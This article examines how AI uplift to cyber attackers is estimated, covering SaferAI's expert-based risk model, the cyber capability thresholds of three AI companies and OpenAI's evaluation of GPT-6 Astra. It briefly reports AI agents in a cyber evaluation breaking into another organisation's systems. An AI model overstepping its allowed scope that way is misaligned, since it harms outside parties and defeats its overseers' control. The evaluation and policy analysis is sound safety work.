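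They then linked each factor to a benchmark. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities that a model must find, exploit or fix. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked what value each factor would take if attackers had a model that could solve a given task and all easier ones. The best models of autumn 2025 solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

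### Human and simulated experts

No data connect a benchmark score to quantities such as the number of ransomware groups, so Murray and colleagues used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

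A single scenario can require 50 such sets of estimates from each expert, so the nine human experts covered only ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Both groups estimated the small-company scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if one group's figures for actors, attempts and damage are each half the other's, its estimate of total harm is an eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the total increase in harm were more than ten times the simulated experts'.

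The human experts also disagreed, especially about quantities. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, to allow for being wrong. The correlation between distance from the group average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.80 between experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. For total harm, the mean of the human estimates was above the middle half of the distribution because a minority of very high values raised it substantially.

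### Seven increases and two decreases

Current AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered expected harm in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. That is possible, but the researchers also attribute the decrease to the ranges the simulated experts gave, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. Such ranges can lower the mean even when the best guess rises.

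For quantities, the model uses a distribution with a mean of

$$\mu = \frac{l + 4m + u}{6}$$

where $l$ is the lower limit, $m$ the most likely value and $u$ the upper limit. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, with limits of 1 and 100. The mean is 23.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 12 but gives limits of 5 and 25, the mean falls to 13. The best guess has risen by 20%, and the estimate that enters the harm calculation has fallen by 45%. The same effect could be hiding some of the uplift in the other scenarios, so the count of seven out of nine is itself uncertain.

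Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the model may help with relative judgements, such as which defences to prioritise. Even relative judgements need care, because changing the width of a range can turn an increase into a decrease.

### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

The SaferAI model separates three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the ratio of the probability of success with AI to the probability without it, which is 1.2 in the invented case above. Volume uplift is the same ratio for total attempts by all actors, which is 1.5 × 2 = 3. Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims, and it has no formula.

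Volume uplift combines two effects that are worth separating in an uplift study. Attempts could increase because experienced groups work faster, which is closer to speed uplift, or because newcomers become able to attack, which is closer to completion uplift.

The largest volume uplifts were in phishing and data theft. But attempts per actor, the factor that faster development would change most directly, was not the main driver of change in any scenario. According to the simulated experts, attackers who try more often run a greater risk of being caught and may lack the infrastructure for more attacks. This is only model output, but it is a plausible reason to expect faster development alone to have a limited effect.

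To assess target uplift, the researchers compared attacks on small and large victims. They found no clear sign that AI would shift ransomware groups towards large companies. For infrastructure, the number of attackers pursuing large sites rose relative to the number pursuing small ones, but successful attacks on large sites rose less. Entirely new attacks are even harder to model. If amateurs have never attacked a certain kind of plant, the baseline is zero, so no ratio can be calculated.

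### Objections to the model

The links between benchmarks and harm are subjective. Murray and colleagues accept this and would prefer controlled trials, but point out that nobody could run a realistic trial of state spies attacking real targets, or test models that don't exist yet. They also argue that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, and that nuclear safety relies on expert judgement too. These are good reasons to build such a model, but not to trust its output, because nobody has yet compared the estimates with later changes in actual harm.

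The link is especially weak for phishing, which had the largest estimated increase even though neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people into helping an attacker). Benchmarks can also stop being informative. Once a model solves every task on a benchmark, the SaferAI estimate cannot rise any further, however much better later models are. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag test between August and November 2025. OpenAI has since retired its internal test of this kind because newer models had saturated it.

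A second objection is that the four factors are not independent. In the invented case, newcomers might be less skilled than the existing groups. If the 10 original groups succeed 25% of the time and 5 new ones succeed 10% of the time, the number of groups rises by a factor of 1.5, but the number of successes rises by a factor of only 1.2. The multiplication still works if the probability is the average for all 15 groups, 20%, but not if somebody estimates the number of groups and the probability separately and forgets that AI has changed who the attackers are.

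The researchers handle part of this problem. They ask experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous one, and each simulation draws all its factors from the same expert, which keeps a pessimistic expert's estimates together. Neither method ensures that the expert has considered how more attackers would affect the average attack.

The model leaves out what defenders gain from AI. If better defences cut the 30% probability of success to 20%, the total uplift in the invented case would fall from 3.6 to 2.4. Murray and colleagues reply that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and that others can add defences to the model later. The first point may hold for small companies that are slow to install updates, but it is less convincing for large software companies, which now use AI to find and fix flaws in their own products.

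The model also assumes that all attackers can get around any safeguards. If only a quarter of attackers could, and the rest stayed at the baseline, the uplift would fall from 3.6 to about 1.65 (1 plus a quarter of the 2.6 increase).

An expected value can hide rare disasters. A 1% chance of $10 billion in damage has the same expected value as a certain loss of $100 million, but a government might prepare for them very differently. The researchers suggest estimating extreme losses separately and reporting the probability that damage exceeds a given amount.

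### How three companies word their thresholds

AI companies rarely base safety decisions on estimates like these. Their frameworks usually set a capability threshold and require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. Murray and colleagues object that this approach doesn't measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it. But a company can test a model against a capability threshold before anyone has been harmed.

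**OpenAI.** Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, either of which is enough:

- Without human intervention, the model can find unknown flaws and build working exploits, at every level of severity, for "many hardened real-world critical systems".
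- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new end-to-end strategies for attacking hardened targets.

Both conditions concern autonomy, and neither mentions uplift, a baseline or cost. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying these conditions in September, however, and does not appear to have published a replacement.

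The emphasis on autonomy makes sense because OpenAI also wants to prevent harm that no human attacker intends. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into another organisation's systems. Uplift is undefined in such a case because there is no human attacker whose results with and without AI could be compared.

**Google DeepMind.** Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote sets the baseline as a world without generative AI. The framework gives no figure for "sufficient" or "severe", and says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The cyber threshold doesn't mention cost, although the threshold for automating AI research requires costs comparable to those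 of human researchers.

Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the main one, to warn that a model may reach it before the next full assessment. The main threshold measures the total effect of AI, but when deciding whether to release a model, Google can also consider what other public models already offer, so the decision can depend on the marginal effect of one more model. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

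**Anthropic's** policy originally tied safeguards to capability levels and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a substantial revision in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports that outside reviewers can examine. It has no separate section on cyber attacks, so it is harder to compare with the other two frameworks.

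### The evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

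OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in a component of web browsers. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated because the model could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with another that it remembered. On a newer version of the test that used only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

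The most direct evidence comes from two long tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and standard tools, then monitored the tests for safety and checked the results without offering ideas. In the first test, Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and had a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections and asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second test, Astra exploited a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

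These tests strongly support the claim about autonomy, although in the browser test a person had to notice the missing protections. They are weaker evidence for the claim about "many" hardened systems, because they cover only two. OpenAI also gives no success rate for them, so readers can't tell how often such attempts fail.

In Irregular's tests on one set of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, including some involving browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular also estimated that each solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about attackers' costs, but it has no bearing on either Critical condition.

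Whether Astra meets the first condition therefore depends on what counts as "hardened" and how many systems are "many", and OpenAI defines neither term. The second condition has some outside support from the UK AI Security Institute, which considered its Zero Energy results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models, although the Zero Energy network had no active defenders. The rating seems reasonable for a threshold that triggers extra safeguards, since waiting for proof on dozens of systems would mean developing the model without those safeguards.

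### Which thresholds can be tested

The available measures suit some parts of these thresholds much better than others:

| Claim in a threshold | Best available test | What the test can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model exploits unknown flaws without human help | Long unaided runs on real software | Whether it can do so on the systems tried |
| It does so on many hardened systems | The same runs on a list of systems fixed in advance | Little, until somebody defines "many" and "hardened" |
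| It carries out a new kind of attack from a high-level goal | Cyber ranges with active defenders | Part of the claim, since experts must judge what is new |
| It gives attackers uplift | Trials, or cost with and without the model | The uplift for one actor, task and date |
| It adds expected harm at severe scale | Models such as SaferAI's | A rough range based on expert judgement |

Google's threshold is closest to what the public cares about and is the hardest to test. A trial might show that novices complete an exercise more often with AI, and DeepMind's attack-chain framework could show which stages now take fewer resources, but neither shows how many attackers there would be or how much damage they would do.

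A rough risk model can still show whether an AI model crosses a threshold, provided the threshold is far from the estimates. In the invented case, baseline damage is $10 million a year. Suppose one group of experts estimates an uplift of 3.6 and another estimates 36. The additional damage is then $26 million or $350 million a year. If "severe" means at least $500 million, both groups would place the AI model below the threshold, despite the tenfold gap between their estimates. If it means at least $100 million, only the first group would. If a company published its figure for "severe", outsiders could see whether the experts' disagreement affects the conclusion.

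Capability thresholds can also miss harm that requires little technical skill. Amateur phishing had the largest estimated increase of SaferAI's nine scenarios. But a model that only made phishing more profitable would meet neither of OpenAI's Critical conditions, because deceiving ordinary people doesn't require a new exploit or an attack on a hardened target. Whether it met Google's threshold would depend on whether a very large number of small frauds counts as a "high impact" attack.
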